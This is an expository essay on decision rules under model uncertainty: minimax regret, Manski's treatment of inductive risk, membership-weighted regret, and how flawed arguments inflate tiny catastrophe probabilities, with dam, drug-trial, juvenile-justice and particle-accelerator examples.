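For the dam, these rules give opposite answers. The largest loss is 300 if the engineers keep the spillway and 320 if they enlarge it, so minimax favours keeping it. This is a poor reason to keep it, because the extreme flood overwhelms both spillways and the two losses differ only by the cost of the wasted work. The largest regret is 110 for keeping the spillway and 20 for enlarging it, so a planner who minimises maximum regret enlarges it. But enlarging it is the wrong action under the mild model, which the engineers favour.

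The engineers can think mild floods the most likely and still pay to limit what they would lose if they were wrong. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists, as scientists, must accept or reject hypotheses. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that a decision-maker doesn't have to do either when the evidence fits several theories.

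Neither rule uses probabilities, which is their greatest weakness. Even if the moderate model had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, minimax regret would still lead the town to spend the $20 million. Statisticians have objected to such rules for decades. The Bayesian Bruno de Finetti called minimax "quite untenable", and Neyman answered that he and Egon Pearson had never meant it as a dogma. They devised it for people who bear the losses from their errors and may wish to limit the largest loss.

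Minimax regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the engineers could demolish the dam for $200 million and avoid all flood damage. Under the extreme model, the best available loss falls from 300 to 200, so the regret of enlarging the spillway rises to 120. The largest regret of keeping it is still 110, and that of demolition is 190. Adding demolition therefore means that a planner who minimises maximum regret switches from enlarging the spillway to keeping it, even though the planner does not choose demolition and the losses from the other two options are unchanged. A regulator who uses this rule has to defend the list of actions as well as the list of models.

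### Judging a rule outside its own model

Doubt about the model can also enter when someone chooses the rule. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, starts from a common practice in economics, which is to estimate a model and then take the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Economists usually defend this by proving that the estimate behaves well when the model is correct. Manski proposes to judge the rule over every state of the world that the decision-maker thinks possible, including those outside the model. If S is the set of these states and w(a, s) is the welfare from action a in state s, the maximum regret of a rule c is

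max over s in S of [max over a of w(a, s) − E_s w(c(data), s)]

Here E_s is the average over the datasets that state s could produce. On this view, a model is useful if the rule based on it keeps this number small.

The drug trial shows how the ranking of rules can change. Suppose the regulator believes that trials may overstate the benefit by anything from 0 to 2 days, for example because they recruit unusually suitable patients:

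| Approve if the estimate exceeds | Maximum regret if the trial is unbiased | Maximum regret if it may overstate the benefit by 0 to 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| 1 day | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1.645 days (the 5% test) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The lenient rule is the best of the three if the model is correct, but the worst once the regulator allows for bias. The 5% test now looks better than it did, but only by accident, because nobody based its cutoff on the likely size of the bias. A cutoff of 1 day, the middle of the range, is better still.

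*Learning Against Nature (2026)* derives this kind of caution from doubt about how the data arise, though such caution can look like a failure to learn from evidence. A decision-maker who minimises maximum regret and fears that the data are less precise than they seem draws weaker conclusions from them than the usual calculation would support.

Manski gives the example of juvenile offenders in Utah. Of the 11% whom judges confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of the rest. Someone who assumes that judges assigned the sentences as if at random would therefore stop confining offenders. But judges may have confined the boys who were most likely to offend again, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of confinement.

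Even without assumptions about how judges chose, the data limit how well each policy could do. If judges confined everyone, the share of boys with no new offence would be at least 2.5% (0.23 × 0.11), if confinement failed with every boy who actually avoided it, and at most 91.5% (2.5% + 89%), if it worked with all of them. If judges confined nobody, the share would be between 36.5% and 47.5%. Confining everyone could therefore be up to 45 percentage points worse than confining nobody, and confining nobody could be up to 55 points worse than confining everyone. Confining everyone has the smaller maximum regret, but the model-based rule recommends the reverse.

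This shows clearly that the choice depends on the model's assumption, but it is a weak argument for confinement. The 55 points depend on the possibility that every boy whom judges did not confine would have stayed out of trouble if confined. The boys actually confined had a success rate of 23%, and an official who rules out rates above 88% for the others should confine nobody. The calculation also counts nothing against confinement itself. Treating it as equivalent to six extra reoffenders per hundred boys would be enough to reverse the choice.

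The choice therefore depends on which states the decision-maker considers possible. The same is true of surveys in which some people do not answer. Suppose 30% are missing from a very large survey that asks a yes-or-no question. An analyst can report the respondents' average, which assumes that the missing people are similar, or assume that half of the missing people would say yes. If the missing people could have any share of yes answers, the first method can be wrong by up to 30 points and the second by up to 15. If their share is within 50 points of the respondents', both can be wrong by up to 15. If it is within 20 points, the first can be wrong by only 6 points and the second still by 15. Assuming that half would say yes is therefore safer only when the analyst knows too little about the missing people to rule out a difference of more than 50 points.

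Dominitz and Manski try to avoid a sharp division between possible and impossible states. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and multiply its regret by that number. Unlike probabilities, the degrees do not have to add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski also include a residual state for whatever nobody has thought of. Nobody can calculate losses in an unknown state, so the decision-maker has to set bounds on how much they could differ between the available actions.

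In the dam example, suppose the mild model has a membership of 1 and the other two have 0.1. The largest weighted regret is 11 for keeping the spillway and 20 for enlarging it, so the engineers keep it. Suppose they then add a residual state with a membership of 0.3, in which a larger spillway might save anything from nothing to $100 million. The largest weighted regret for keeping the existing spillway rises to 30, so they enlarge it. Dominitz and Manski present this as a version of the precautionary principle, which favours options less exposed to unpleasant surprises.

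The method makes the planner's fear of surprises explicit, but it is hard to justify choosing 0.3 over 0.1, and the decision here depends on which is used. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to assign the residual state a number, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

For most decisions, a small chance that the whole analysis is mistaken changes little. It matters much more when experts report that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe X only on the condition A, that its argument is sound. The probability that people need is

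P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The answer is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own calculation more precise would hardly change it.

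Ord and colleagues had in mind particle accelerators, which some people feared might produce a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State put the second risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. It had relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would be around to observe a universe in which the Earth had not survived.

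Experts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The two doubtful numbers in the formula have very different support. For P(not A), Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases. Stark's distinction between rates and probabilities applies here, because these figures are rates and the accelerator report is not a random draw from the medical literature. Physicists had also checked it with unusual care. Still, the rates make it hard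 to believe that a long argument has less than one chance in a billion of being wrong.

P(X | not A) has no such support. Ord and colleagues say that it is the hardest term to estimate and that few people would dispute "that we really have very little idea" of its value. The result depends heavily on it. With P(not A) at 10⁻³, the formula gives:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
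|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the Brookhaven analysis, they got a limit of 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original.

By Stark's standard, 10⁻⁶ is an invented probability, and an official who announced it as the risk would repeat the mistake that the formula was meant to expose. Ord and colleagues call their figures for the accelerators illustrative, and their case does not depend on the exact values. Anyone who relies on the reported 10⁻⁹ has to believe that the second term is no larger than that. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, they have to believe that a catastrophe would have at most one chance in a million even if the argument failed. The report gives no reason to believe this, because it deals only with the case in which the argument succeeds. The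 formula can therefore show that a tiny probability lacks support without showing what the true probability is.

They are less convincing when they apply the formula to their own paper. They suppose a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the reported 10⁻⁹ should stand. Averaging this with 10⁻⁶ gives about 10⁻⁷, which they take to show that their conclusion survives serious doubt. But the average is still large only because they began with 10⁻⁶, which came from the one-in-a-thousand guess about what happens if the argument fails.

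Their practical advice is sounder than any of the numbers. They want independent teams to repeat the calculations, critics to look for ways the disaster could happen, and analysts to support the conclusion with separate arguments. A later report on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used separate arguments. It argued that any black holes the collider produced would decay at once, and that if they did not, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If one flaw in ten would affect both, the chance is about one in 10,000, so the second argument helps most when it relies on different physics.

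Analysts can also report the doubt without turning it into a probability. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, recommend giving each important number a "pedigree", a set of scores for how well evidence and method support it. They describe a Dutch calculation that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, in a country with 110 cases. Reviewers found 35 assumptions behind it. Those that most influenced the result tended to have the weakest support, especially the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all.

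A minister who would not pay to move the lines even to prevent half a case a year can decide without settling whether the link is causal, provided the other assumptions could not push the figure much higher. If the minister would pay, he or she has to judge whether the link is causal, and estimating the 0.5 more precisely would not help with that.
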